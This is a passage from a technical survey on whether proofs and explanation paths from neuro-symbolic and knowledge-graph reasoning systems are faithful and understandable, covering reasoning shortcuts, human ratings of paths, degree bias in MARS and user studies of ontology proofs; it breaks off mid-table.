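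For some functions, a decision tree must have paths with redundant conditions. Suppose an alarm should sound if at least one of ten sensors trips. A tree tests the sensors one at a time. Whichever sensor it tests first, the alarm sounds if that sensor has tripped, and otherwise the same problem remains with nine sensors. The longest path to an alarm therefore lists nine sensors that did not trip and one that did, although the last sensor alone is enough. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that any tree that exactly computes "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ" has a path with m conditions for which a single condition suffices.

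They also found the problem in published trees that other researchers had optimized to be small, where between 55 and 75 percent of the paths contained unnecessary conditions. One path had five conditions when two were enough. Removing unnecessary conditions takes little computation. A program tries leaving out each condition in turn and removes it if no path to a different prediction becomes possible.

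Proofs from logic programs need not have this kind of redundancy. Ten rules of the form "the alarm sounds if sensor k trips" describe the alarm exactly, and each proof cites a single sensor. Redundancy in proofs comes from unnecessary conditions in the rules or from detours, like the one in DeepProofLog's WN18RR example. A similar procedure can remove it by leaving out the cited facts one at a time and using the prover to check whether the rules and remaining facts still imply the query.

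In the Paris example, the procedure drops the fact about the Olympics only if the program also contains the shorter rule about capitals. Otherwise it keeps the fact, because the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The procedure therefore finds facts that are unnecessary given the rules, but it can miss facts that are irrelevant in the world.

A shorter proof can also be a worse account of the model's score. Two facts are enough to prove that Germany lies in Europe, but the model's score for that claim came from nine proofs that cite 18 facts. Removing the other 16 would make the argument more convincing, but it would also leave out part of what produced the score.

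### What people thought of 102,694 paths

These examples show how a valid proof can give a poor reason, but not how often. In *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021) produced the largest set of human judgements on this question, a benchmark called BIMR. They mainly studied models such as MINERVA, which uses reinforcement learning to walk from entity to entity through a knowledge graph and presents its path as the explanation.

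They first built a graph, WD15K, with 15,817 entities, 182 relations and 176,524 facts. Most of the entities come from FB15k-237, a widely used sample of Freebase, and the relations come from Wikidata, whose relation names are easier to read. They set aside 5 percent of the facts for testing. For each test fact, a program searched the training facts for every path of up to three steps between the two entities, and it found about 16 million paths in total.

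Nobody could rate that many, so Lv and colleagues assumed that a path's quality depends mostly on its relations and replaced the entities with variables, which reduced the paths to 96,019 rules. They then ran AnyBURL, which found 36,065 rules in the training data, and sorted their own rules into groups by the confidence AnyBURL gave them. Experts rated 500 rules from each group on a scale from 0 to 1.

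| Group | Rules | Paths | Average rating in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.01 | 15,458 | 14.8 million | 0.216 |
| Confidence below 0.01 | 5,534 | 0.7 million | 0.005 |
| Not found by AnyBURL | 75,027 | 0.8 million | 0.069 |

The annotators reviewed every rule only in the first group, which covers most of the paths. For each rule, they saw up to ten actual paths (102,694 in all) and judged each path reasonable (1 point), partly reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). The rule's score is the average over its paths. Each rule in the other two groups received its group's average from the table.

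Under one rule, a film's cast includes the spouse of its producer. The rule correctly predicts that Rani Mukherjee acted in *Veer-Zaara*, which Aditya Chopra produced, and that Julie Andrews acted in *Victor/Victoria*, which Blake Edwards produced. The annotators gave it 0. Mukherjee and Chopra married ten years after their film came out, so the marriage can't explain her casting. Under another rule, people play the instrument their occupation uses. The path from Sheryl Crow through "guitarist" to "guitar" scored 1, but the same path for Carly Simon scored 0.5, so the ratings contain some noise.

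Lv and colleagues then computed three measures for each system:

- **Path recall** is the share of test facts for which the system finds at least one path to the correct entity.
- **Local interpretability** is the average rating of the system's best path for the facts where it finds one.
- **Global interpretability** is the product of the two, so a fact without a path counts as 0.

The table gives these measures on a scale from 0 to 100, along with Hits@1. MultiHop and RuleGuider are path-walking models like MINERVA, and the table shows the version of each with the highest global score.

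| System | Path recall | Local | Global | Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural LP | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 | 19.0 |
| AMIE+ | 77.0 | 42.1 | 32.4 | 30.2 |
| AnyBURL | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 | 45.9 |
| MINERVA | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 | 37.5 |
| MultiHop | 89.4 | 30.6 | 27.4 | 41.8 |
| RuleGuider | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 | 38.8 |
| Best-rated path available | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 | – |

AnyBURL has the highest global score, 38.0, while the best path-walking model reaches only 30.6. Neural LP, which learns rules as products of matrices, has by far the best paths but finds one for only about a tenth of the test facts. It ranks the correct entity first for 19.0 percent of the test facts, so for at least 8.8 percent it does so without finding a path.

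The rules' scores seem to be a fair substitute for judging every path. To check, Lv and colleagues had people directly rate 300 paths from each system, with three annotators per path. The resulting global scores differed from the benchmark's by 1.8 points on average. When they used the confidence of mined rules instead of human ratings, the average difference was 11.8 to 18.5 points, depending on the miner. This weakens one argument for the premise about good reasons, that rules with high confidence are likely to be sensible.

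### When the graph contains no good reason

In one of the paper's cases, a model has to complete mannerOfDeath(chuck_connors, ?). It correctly answers "natural causes" by following a path through Los Angeles. The rule behind this path is roughly that people die in the same manner as others with ties to the same city. Lv and colleagues explain that many people were born or died in Los Angeles and that natural causes are the most common manner of death. A path from Connors through the city to another person will therefore usually end at the right answer.

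Salmon's test shows the problem with this. Suppose 80 percent of all deaths in the graph are from natural causes, and so are 80 percent of the deaths connected with Los Angeles. The rule then has a confidence of about 0.8, which looks high, but the connection with Los Angeles doesn't change the probability of a natural death. A miner that compared each rule's confidence with the overall frequency of the answer would reject the rule.

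There may have been no better path for the model to choose. The last row of the table shows the result of choosing the highest-rated path for every test fact. Nearly every fact has some path, but the average rating of the best one is only 63.4. Since a perfect score is 100, at least 36.6 percent of these true facts have no path that the benchmark counts as fully reasonable. The share with no sensible path may be somewhat smaller, because noise can pull a sensible rule below a perfect score and the search stopped at three steps. But many facts don't follow from anything else in the graph. For example, a person's medical history would explain how they died, but a graph of films, places and marriages doesn't contain it.

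This creates a conflict between two premises of the argument for full interpretability. If a system has to give a proof for every decision, it will sometimes use a bad one. If it accepts only good proofs, it will leave many questions unanswered, as Neural LP's 10.2 percent suggests. A system can avoid this choice by letting an embedding model answer when the rules cannot, but then some of its decisions have no proof.

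### Better rules and more demanding judges

The low ratings in BIMR partly reflect how many weak rules it includes, since a confidence of 0.01 was enough for the top group. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li mined rules with a confidence of at least 0.1 and selected those with the highest head coverage, the share of a relation's known facts that the rule correctly predicts. Three annotators rated each rule from 1 (not logically sound) to 3 (logically sound). The average was 2.36 for 100 rules from FB15k-237 and 2.58 for 100 rules from two larger versions of Freebase.

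On a scale from 0 to 1, these averages would be 0.68 and 0.79, compared with 0.216 for BIMR's top group. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but careful selection seems to help. Kinship rules, which often hold by definition, should score even higher. The premise about good reasons is therefore much more plausible for Family than for a graph like WD15K.

Experts may expect more than a sensible rule. Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita built REx, a path-walking system for finding new uses for existing drugs. MINERVA receives a reward whenever it reaches the right entity. REx multiplies this reward by a measure of how specific the path is, based on how rarely its entities appear in the graph, which discourages vague steps such as "is an anticancer agent". Two life sciences graduates compared ten of its explanations with MINERVA's and preferred REx in every case,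 which is encouraging, though the sample is very small.

A larger study suggests that experts also disagree about what makes a reason good. Nunes, Guerreiro and Pesquita (2026), in *Agentic Personas for Adaptive Scientific Explanations with Knowledge Graphs*, asked 11 biomedical experts to rate explanations from four systems, including MINERVA and REx, for validity, relevance and completeness. In 13 of the 15 written responses, experts wanted detailed biological mechanisms and specific relations such as "binds". In the other two, they preferred simpler accounts with more general context. When 22 other participants answered questions about their preferences, they split 10 to 12 between these two preferences.

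The researchers then trained a version of REx for each group, and the 22 participants consistently preferred the version that matched their taste. A language model had also adapted the accompanying text to each group, so some of the preference may be for the wording rather than the path. Either way, a single average rating can hide disagreement among experts about whether a given detail is a good reason or irrelevant.

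### A bad reason, honestly shown

Lv and colleagues call their measures "interpretability", but the annotators judged only whether a path was a reasonable ground for believing a fact, not how any model had reached its answer. The ratings therefore measure what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. An implausible path can still be faithful to the model's reasoning.

In this study, AnyBURL scored each candidate by the most confident rule that derives it, so the path that goes with this rule accounts for the candidate's score. Yet AnyBURL's paths received an average rating of only 38.4. The most natural interpretation is that AnyBURL's reasons are often bad and the paths show them accurately, so the defect is in the reasons rather than the explanation. A developer who sees that the model infers manners of death from cities can delete the rule. If the system had shown a more sensible explanation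 instead, the developer would not have known that anything was wrong.

By contrast, a plausible but unfaithful path would do very well on this benchmark. The procedure that scored 63.4 uses no model. It takes the correct answer and looks up the path that people liked best. A path looked up in the same way for an entity that RotatE predicted would also rate well, even though the path played no part in the prediction.

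Such a path may still be a useful explanation of the world. Jakhar, Dumontier and Celebi (2026), in *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs*, start with a drug and a disease it treats and search a graph for the biological mechanism that connects them. They have no prediction to explain, so it makes sense to judge the results by their agreement with mechanisms that experts have recorded. For a second graph, which lacks such records, three language models rate the results for plausibility, coherence and other qualities. These ratings could not show why a classifier had recommended the drug.

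Aiming for plausibility can also make explanations misleading. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging explanations, notes the concern that rewarding plausibility might encourage deception. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) provides some evidence that plausible explanations can mislead judges, although its judges are AI models that evaluate answers to questions about images. Changing the explanations while keeping the answers fixed affected the models' verdicts, by amounts that varied between models and datasets.

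Whether a proof gives a good reason therefore needs to be tested separately from whether it settles the decision. DeepProofLog's developers could ask several experts to rate all its rules and to judge a random sample of proofs of both true and false statements. Low ratings would be evidence that the rules are poor reasons to believe the conclusions, but would not show that the proofs are inaccurate records of what the prover did. Even if the ratings were high, the network might not weigh the proofs for the reasons experts find convincing.

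## Whether the model uses its symbols and rules as they read

A valid proof about Italy does not guarantee that the symbol europe means Europe, or that the model relied on the neighbour rule when it ranked europe first, though a reader will assume both. In systems that work from images, a neural network must connect the symbols to what the images show, and it can do so wrongly even when the final answers are right. In a knowledge graph, the symbols are already in the data, but a model may still reach its answers while relying little on the rules.

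### Where the proof stops

Much of the research on wrongly connected symbols uses MNIST addition. MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits, and the task is to add the digits in two images. In DeepProbLog, a programmer writes down the rule of addition, and a network supplies the digits through a neural predicate, which is a logical symbol whose probability comes from a neural network. Here the predicate is digit, and digit(A, 2) means that image A shows a 2. A proof that two images add up to 5 might look like this:

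sum(A, B, 5) ← digit(A, 2), digit(B, 3), 2 + 3 = 5

Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the proof starts from digit(A, 2), so it doesn't explain why the network read the image as a 2. The reason is somewhere in the network's weights.

The way such systems learn makes the meaning of the symbol less certain still. Training examples normally come with the sum but not the digits, because labelling every symbol takes a lot of work. The network therefore has to work out the digits from the sums. Suppose it gives image A a probability of 0.9 of being a 2 and 0.1 of being a 1, and image B a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 4. Two combinations add up to 5, so the probability of the correct sum is

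0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Another network might assign A probabilities of 0.9 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 4, and B probabilities of 0.8 for a 2 and 0.2 for a 1. The probability of the correct sum would still be 0.74. Training rewards only that probability, so it doesn't favor the first network over this one.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning symbols to inputs that fits the training labels as well as any model can but does not match the true symbols. Because the fit cannot improve, longer training or more examples of the same kind will not correct the shortcut.

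Suppose images of 2 and 3 occur in the training data only together, always with the sum 5, and the network reads each image separately. It can then read every 2 as some digit a and every 3 as some digit b, as long as a + b = 5. Six readings (a, b) satisfy this: (0, 5), (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 0). The intended reading is (2, 3), and the other five are shortcuts. Adding a pair of 2s with the sum 4 to the data removes all five shortcuts, because a + a = 4 means that a must be 2 and b must be 3.

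The same reasoning gives a general count. Let g be a combination of true symbols, and let β be the rules, which turn a combination of symbols into an answer. A mapping α from true symbols to the symbols the network reads fits the data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

One of the mappings that pass this test is intended, and the rest are shortcuts. The number of shortcuts grows quickly if the network processes both images together, because it can then map each pair separately. For example, ten pairs of digits add up to 9, and the network could map each one to any of the ten. That gives 10¹⁰ possible mappings for this one sum.

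Weaker labels make the problem worse. Marra and colleagues describe a version of the task with three images and no labels, where the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can satisfy this requirement by classifying every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. Every proof would then be valid, even though the symbols would carry no information about the images.

A driving task shows why this could matter outside arithmetic. Under the rules, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and a network learns to recognize both from images labelled only with the correct action. If the network represents pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time it should. When someone crosses an empty street with no traffic lights, the car stops, but the proof gives a red light as the reason. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving this network into an ambulance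 that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, in which case the ambulance would drive towards the pedestrian.

A formal check might not catch the mistake either. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of research on shortcuts, points out that tools for verifying a property such as "the car always stops for pedestrians" use a trained network's symbol for pedestrians. If the symbol is wrong, the tools verify a different property.

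### How often shortcuts appear

Even when a shortcut fits the data, training may not find it. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on MNIST addition with every combination of digits in the data. Besides DeepProbLog, they used the Semantic Loss, which penalizes a network for breaking the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks, which turn the rules into formulas over degrees of truth. They kept 30 runs of each that fitted the sums almost perfectly. When the network saw both images together, 96.7 percent of the DeepProbLog runs learned a shortcut, as did 82.9 percent of the Semantic Loss runs and all of the Logic Tensor Network runs. When the network had to process each image separately, none of the runs learned a shortcut.

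Reading the images separately works here because the data are complete. Every digit d also appears with another d, and their sum, 2d, identifies it. A harder version uses only 16 of the 100 possible pairs for training, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then swap even digits for odd ones and still get the training sums right. The table shows F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for the sums and the digits. All the networks read the images separately.

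| Training signal | DeepProbLog: sums | DeepProbLog: digits | Semantic Loss: sums | Semantic Loss: digits | Logic Tensor Networks: sums | Logic Tensor Networks: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sums only | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| plus some digit labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| plus digit labels and a push to use all digits equally | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |

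When trained with labels only for the sums, the systems got most sums right but identified almost no digits correctly. A valid proof of a correct sum would therefore nearly always have contained wrong digits. Adding digit labels helped greatly only in combination with another measure, and even then not for every system.

The results were less extreme on the driving task, which used BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no symbols and four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the symbols. Adding labels for the symbols raised the symbol score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Someone choosing between the two versions by action score would therefore pick the one with the worse explanations.

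### The price of the intended meaning

Developers can change the rules, the data, the training objective or the network's design. The problem with images of 2 and 3 starts with six readings that fit the sum 5, so it is small enough to show what several of these changes achieve.

| Change | What developers must supply | Readings left |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 6 |
| require that the images can be redrawn from the symbols | a second network | 6 |
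| also ask whether the first digit is greater | one more label per pair | 3 |
| also ask for the product | one more label per pair | 2 |
| add a pair of 2s with the sum 4 | a new kind of example | 1 |
| label some images as 2 | digit labels | 1 |

Redrawing the images rules out readings that merge two digits into one, because the second network would lack the information to draw the right digit, but none of the six readings merges digits. The product leaves two readings because 2 × 3 and 3 × 2 are both 6. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives a similar example, with the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, and states that the sum and product together leave only the intended reading. That seems wrong, since swapping the two digits of a pair changes neither the sum nor the product. A second task can still help a great deal when the digits also occur in other pairs. In one of the 2023 experiments, DeepProbLog's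 digit score was 0.0 after training on sums, 37.6 after training on products and 99.8 after training on both.

Labelling the symbols is the most dependable remedy, but it can take a lot of work. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of symbols, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. The 21 symbols of the driving task allow 2²¹ combinations, about 2.1 million, although many of them never occur on a road. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the labelling by using prototypes. People label a few examples of each symbol, and the network classifies a new input by its distance from the average of those examples. Prototypes noticeably improved the symbols even in the driving task. According to the overview, though, neither prototypes nor full labelling has removed all shortcuts there, and prototypes work only if inputs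 with the same symbol form a cluster in the network's internal space.

Changes to the logical part require no extra labels but offer weaker guarantees. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) encodes rules and constraints together in one matrix and finds that how a system connects its logic to the network matters for reducing shortcuts.

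Developers can check for shortcuts before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of arithmetic, logic and driving tasks with known shortcuts. It includes a program, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts by translating the condition on α into a logical formula and counting the formula's solutions. The program needs the rules and the combinations of true symbols in the training data, and it assumes that the network processes separate parts of the input separately. A newer procedure by Takemura and others, described in the overview, checks only whether any shortcut exists.

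If the count is zero, each input has one correct set of symbols, and each set has one correct answer, then any model that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the intended symbols. This holds for DeepProbLog and for other systems that meet a condition on how their logic treats uncertain symbols. The result assumes unlimited data, so it does not show how close a model trained on limited data comes to learning the intended symbols.

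Systems that learn both their symbols and their rules can go wrong in more ways, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong symbol. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites a similar guarantee for these systems, again provided that a count reaches zero. But labeling the symbols may not be enough for them, since a model can recognize every symbol correctly and still learn the wrong rule.

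### Showing doubt about a symbol

When developers cannot remove a shortcut, they can try to warn users about it. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that existing systems are highly confident about symbols they have misread. Their method, BEARS, trains several networks to give correct answers while differing as much as possible in how they read the symbols, then averages their predictions. In the driving task, one network might read pedestrians as red lights and another red lights as pedestrians. The averaged prediction then has low confidence for both, but high confidence for green lights, on which the networks agree. Five to ten networks are usually enough, and the method needs no labels for symbols.

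A single ordinary network has trouble representing this kind of uncertainty because it usually assigns probabilities to each symbol independently. Suppose a pair of images could be 2 and 3 or 3 and 2, and the network gives each image an equal chance of being either digit. It then also gives a probability of 0.25 each to two 2s and two 3s, so the probability of the correct sum drops from 1 to 0.5. Training penalizes that drop, which pushes the network toward high confidence in one reading. BEARS avoids the penalty because each of its networks gives one complete reading. NeSyDM, a later method, achieves something similar with one network that fills in the symbols step by step, using the others to predict each one.

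BEARS would change the explanation for the pedestrian on the empty street from "red light" to "red light or pedestrian, equally likely". The symbol would still be faulty, but readers could see that it is unreliable. Developers could also use this uncertainty to choose which symbols to label first, so they would need fewer labels.

### False symbols that make up for bad rules

So far the rules have been correct. If they are incomplete or wrong, a system may need false symbols to reach the right answer. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) calls this symbol hallucination, a term that also covers ordinary shortcuts. In one of its examples, a system called Scallop has to infer a family relationship from a short story. Its rules cannot derive the answer from the true facts, but its network supplies the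 false fact that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and the rules then derive the correct answer from it.

Stein and colleagues compared Scallop with large pretrained models that read the symbols without further training and passed them to the same kind of program. Among the questions that Scallop got right and the pretrained model got wrong, Scallop had used the true symbols in 0 percent of cases for the family stories, 14 percent for questions about pictures of simple objects, and 16 percent for identifying plants from leaves. Scallop's advantage on these questions therefore rarely came from reading the input better. The questions are not typical of all of Scallop's correct answers, because the researchers chose only those that the pretrained model got wrong.

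The figure for leaves depends on human judgement, which was not very consistent. Most raters' labels for the edge and shape of the leaves differed from Scallop's. The raters hardly agreed with one another on texture, so the photographs may not show it clearly enough to judge.

Stein and colleagues conclude that developers should let pretrained models read the symbols. These models learned the ordinary meaning of words like "pedestrian" from a wide range of material, so a single set of rules is less likely to distort that meaning. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably read symbols more accurately but no more transparently.

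### A drug's mechanism of action

While building a system for drug research, DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues (2024, *MARS*) found that a model reasoning over a knowledge graph can misuse its rules.

A drug's mechanism of action is the chain of molecular events through which it works. Cortisone acetate, for example, increases the activity of a protein called the glucocorticoid receptor. This receptor affects COX, a protein involved in inflammation. DeLong and colleagues wanted a system that predicts which biological processes a drug influences and shows the mechanism as a path through a graph. Their graph, MoA-net, has 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins and 86 processes. It contains only facts that a laboratory could establish before clinical trials, because a new compound has no record of side effects or diseases it treats.

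They gave the system six rules, all of the same general form. One of them is

induces(D, B) ← upregulates(D, P₁), interacts(P₁, P₂), participates(P₂, B)

The rule means that drug D influences process B if D increases the activity of a protein P₁, and P₁ interacts with a protein P₂ that takes part in B. The other rules replace "upregulates" with "downregulates", or have zero or two protein interactions instead of one.

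MARS works by reinforcement learning, like MINERVA. An agent starts at a drug and walks up to four steps through the graph. If it ends at a correct process, its reward is

1 + λ × w

where w is the weight of the rule that the path follows, or 0 if it follows none, and λ sets how much the rules count. The researchers tried values of λ from 5 to 10. For a rule with weight 0.5, a successful walk therefore earned between 3.5 and 6 points if it followed the rule and 1 point if it did not.

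In PoLo, the earlier system that MARS extends, the rule weights were fixed in advance. MARS learns them. Every weight starts at 0.5. After each batch of walks, the program looks at pairs of consecutive steps in the successful ones and compares how often each pair occurred with how often it would occur if all pairs were equally common. For each rule it multiplies the ratios of the pairs that make up the rule, which gives a number μ, and updates the weight:

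new w = w + w × 2α × (μ − 1)/(μ + 1)

If a rule consists of two such pairs, with ratios of 1.5 and 2, then μ is 3. The final system uses α = 0.001, so the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.5005. Over many batches, a rule's weight becomes a readable record of how much the agent's successful walks resemble the rule.

### How the shortcut came to light

DeLong and colleagues scored the system in two ways. The standard score counts every correct prediction, while a stricter one counts only predictions whose path follows one of the six rules. The stricter score was consistently lower, so many correct answers came from elsewhere. When the researchers looked at the paths, they found that most followed this pattern:

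induces(D₁, B₂) ← induces(D₁, B₁), induces(D₂, B₁), induces(D₂, B₂)

In words, if two drugs share one effect, they probably share another. This is a sensible guess, but it does not describe a mechanism and is useless for a new compound with no known effects.

The learned weights suggested why the agent preferred this pattern. Rules with two consecutive interactions between proteins had consistently low weights. Protein interactions make up 90 percent of the links in MoA-net, so an agent that enters this part of the graph has many possible next steps and seldom reaches the right process. If a walk that follows a rule succeeded once in 20 attempts and a walk through a similar drug succeeded half the time, rewards of 6 points and 1 point per success would average 0.3 and 0.5 per attempt, which favors the shortcut.

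This pointed to degree bias, where predictions depend on how many links each node has and not on what the links are. To test for it, DeLong and colleagues shuffled the graph with a program that repeatedly picks two links, such as A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B. Every node keeps its number of links, but the links no longer make biological sense. The standard scores barely changed, so the system apparently predicted drug effects about as well from a scrambled graph as from the real one.

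Another test removed the reverse links that let the agent walk from an effect back to a second drug. The standard MRR fell below 0.1, which confirmed that the system had depended on such paths.

### What trimming the graph changed

DeLong and colleagues corrected this by making the protein part of the graph easier to cross. They used a program to remove interactions between the most connected proteins until 10,000 of the original 86,786 interactions were left. They then restored the reverse links, so that the agent could return to the shortcut if it was still advantageous. The table shows the results on the trimmed graph. "MARS, simple weights" updates a weight only when a path matches the entire rule. The last row comes from a formula that counts matching paths and gives less weight to those through highly connected nodes.

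| System | MRR, all paths | MRR, rule-following paths | Hits@1, all paths | Hits@1, rule-following paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 0.450 | 0.137 | 0.342 | 0.130 |
| PoLo | 0.387 | 0.198 | 0.272 | 0.170 |
| MARS, simple weights | 0.433 | 0.229 | 0.330 | 0.220 |
| MARS | 0.395 | 0.535 | 0.230 | 0.394 |
| Path counting | – | 0.508 | – | 0.370 |

MINERVA is the best system by the standard score, on which MARS does not stand out, but MARS is far ahead of the other learning systems by the stricter score. The credit for partly matching a rule therefore mattered in addition to trimming. MARS scores higher when only rule-following paths count, presumably because other paths still push some wrong answers above the right ones. Its lead over plain path counting is small.

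When the researchers shuffled the trimmed graph, MARS's scores dropped sharply, as expected if a system uses the actual links. MARS also recovered the mechanism for all 33 test pairs that had one recorded in an expert database.

However, the trimmed graph leaves out almost nine tenths of the known protein interactions, some of which may belong to real mechanisms. Trimming also removed every test pair that was no longer connected by a directed path of up to four steps, which left 90 to 100 of about 320 pairs. DeLong and colleagues used a random sample to check that a smaller test set did not by itself raise the scores, but the pairs left after trimming were not random, since each was still connected by such a path. As an alternative to trimming, they suggest rewarding specific paths, as REx does.

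They also acknowledge that they cannot say which individual predictions are shortcuts, because nobody can look up whether a guess based on similar drugs was right for a good reason. With MNIST, by contrast, anyone can see that an image is not a 3.

### A rule that matched without guiding

PoLo's most common path linked a drug to a disease through a side effect the drug shares with another drug that treats the disease. This pattern was one of PoLo's rules, and its developers had taken the frequent matches as evidence that the rules guided the system. When DeLong and colleagues retrained PoLo without that rule, the same pattern was still the most common, and the MRR was 0.431, compared with 0.402 in the original study. The agent would have taken these paths without the rule, so the matches were not evidence that the rule guided it.

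DeepProofLog leaves less room for such detours because its prover can take only steps that its rules allow, whereas PoLo and MARS only reward an agent for following the rules. But its network still determines how much each proof counts. If europe appears in far more facts than asia, the network may have learned to favour proofs that end in europe. The embedding model underneath could have the same bias. The DeepProofLog paper does not report how the model's scores vary with the number of links or what happens on a shuffled graph.

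Such a bias would also be harder to notice in DeepProofLog than in MARS. The researchers knew where to look in MARS because two of the six rules had low weights, though they needed the shuffled graph to confirm their suspicion. DeepProofLog has no such weights, but its developers could average the probability of applying each rule over many queries, separately for entities with few and many links. A rule with a high average for well-connected entities and a very low one for others would deserve the same suspicion.

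## Whether people understand the proofs

A person may not understand a model's decision from its proof, even if the model's rules are sensible and it uses them exactly as they read. Only experiments with people can test the premise that whoever reads the proof understands the decision. Most of the relevant experiments come from research on ontologies, which are collections of general statements, such as "every cell is a compound", that a program can reason with. Most ontologies use a language called OWL, which is based on a family of formal languages called description logics.

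### Checking, seeing why and predicting

Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, gave students a proof that there are no cell cultures. This absurd conclusion follows from five statements:

1. Every cell culture contains a cell, and contains only cells.
2. Every cell culture is a material object.
3. Every material object contains an atom.
4. Every cell is a compound.
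5. Nothing is both an atom and a compound.

Statements 2 and 3 imply that a cell culture would contain an atom. Statement 1 implies that this atom would be a cell, and statement 4 implies that it would be a compound, which statement 5 rules out. So no cell culture can exist. Researchers call a set of statements a justification for a conclusion if the conclusion follows from the whole set but not from any smaller part.

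Checking the proof means confirming that every step follows, which a program can do as well as a person. To understand why the conclusion holds, the reader must also notice that under statement 3 the culture contains an atom, while under statement 1 it can contain only cells. A reader who notices this can explain that the error comes from using "contains" for whole cells in statement 1 and for parts of any size in statement 3.

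A reader may also be able to predict what happens in a changed case. For example, without statement 3, nothing puts an atom into the culture, so the conclusion no longer follows. In an ontology, a reader who sees why a conclusion follows can make such predictions with little extra effort, because the program accepts exactly what follows from the statements. In DeepProofLog, seeing why is not enough, because learned weights determine how much each proof counts. A reader can see why Germany's location follows from France's and still not know whether Germany would keep its place in the ranking without the border between them.

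### What readers managed in four studies

Borgwardt and colleagues recruited 16 university students who knew some logic and showed them a ten-minute introduction to description logics. Each student then worked through four medical or biological proofs, including a proof that amputating a finger counts as amputating the whole hand. The proofs came in four formats: a long text, a short text, a long tree diagram in logical notation and a short tree. The students summarized the reasoning aloud, and a logic expert later rated their understanding from the recordings.

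The students rated short proofs as easier than long ones, whether as text or as trees. When they ranked the four formats at the end, 15 of the 16 put the long text third or fourth. Students with more experience of logic found the proofs easier, but this did not measurably change which format suited them.

These ratings show what felt easy. *In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) also reports this experiment, along with three larger online studies whose questions had right and wrong answers.

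| Study | People | Task | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 16 | summarize four proofs aloud and rate their difficulty | – |
| II | 101 | decide which statements follow from others, and fill a gap in a proof | 16.0 of 24 |
| III | 173 | answer 12 questions about four proofs with invented words | 2.4 of 12 |
| IV | 108 | answer 6 questions about two simpler proofs with letters for words | 2.3 of 6 |

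In Study II, guessing "yes" or "no" each time would have scored 12 on average, so 16 is a modest result. In Study III, people had to identify, for example, which statement could replace one of the deductions in a proof, or which parts of a summary were wrong. They missed four fifths of the points. Even the half who had done better on a separate test of general reasoning averaged only 2.9. The questions in Study IV were easier, but people still missed more than three fifths of the points.

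About 61 percent of participants in Study III and 69 percent in Study IV had never worked with propositional logic, the simplest kind. Everyone received the same pay however carefully they worked, and several people finished one of the larger studies in under 15 minutes. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how a trained user would do. They are better evidence that liking an explanation differs from understanding it. In Study III, people ranked tree diagrams above text but answered no better with trees. A developer who asks users whether a proof is clear would learn which format they like, but might learn nothing about what they understood.

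The four studies also do not show whether proofs help at all. Alrabbaa and colleagues never compared readers of a full proof with readers who saw only the justification, and they list this comparison as future work. They also never asked readers what a program would do in a changed case. They wrote the proofs by hand, so there was no trained classifier whose behaviour readers could have predicted.

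There is even less evidence about users of proof-producing classifiers. Jiao and colleagues report no test in which anyone read DeepProofLog's proofs. Biomedical experts judged whether explanatory paths from MINERVA and REx were valid, relevant or complete, but nobody asked them to predict the systems' next answers. The premise that people understand the proofs therefore rests mainly on how easy the displayed proofs look.

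### What makes a proof hard to follow

Length can make a proof hard to understand, but it can mean several things. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) compares proofs in a simple description logic by measures including size and cutwidth. Size is the number of statements in the proof tree, counting repeats. Cutwidth is roughly the number of statements a reader has to keep in mind at once when reading the proof line by line in the best possible order.

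These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose one proof applies a single rule with 25 atoms in its body, about as many as the average sound rule for the graph neural networks trained on LUBM. Another proof also uses 25 facts, but applies the neighbour rule 24 times along a chain of countries. The following counts exclude the rules themselves.

| Proof | Statements | Levels | Statements to keep in mind |
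|---|---|---|---|
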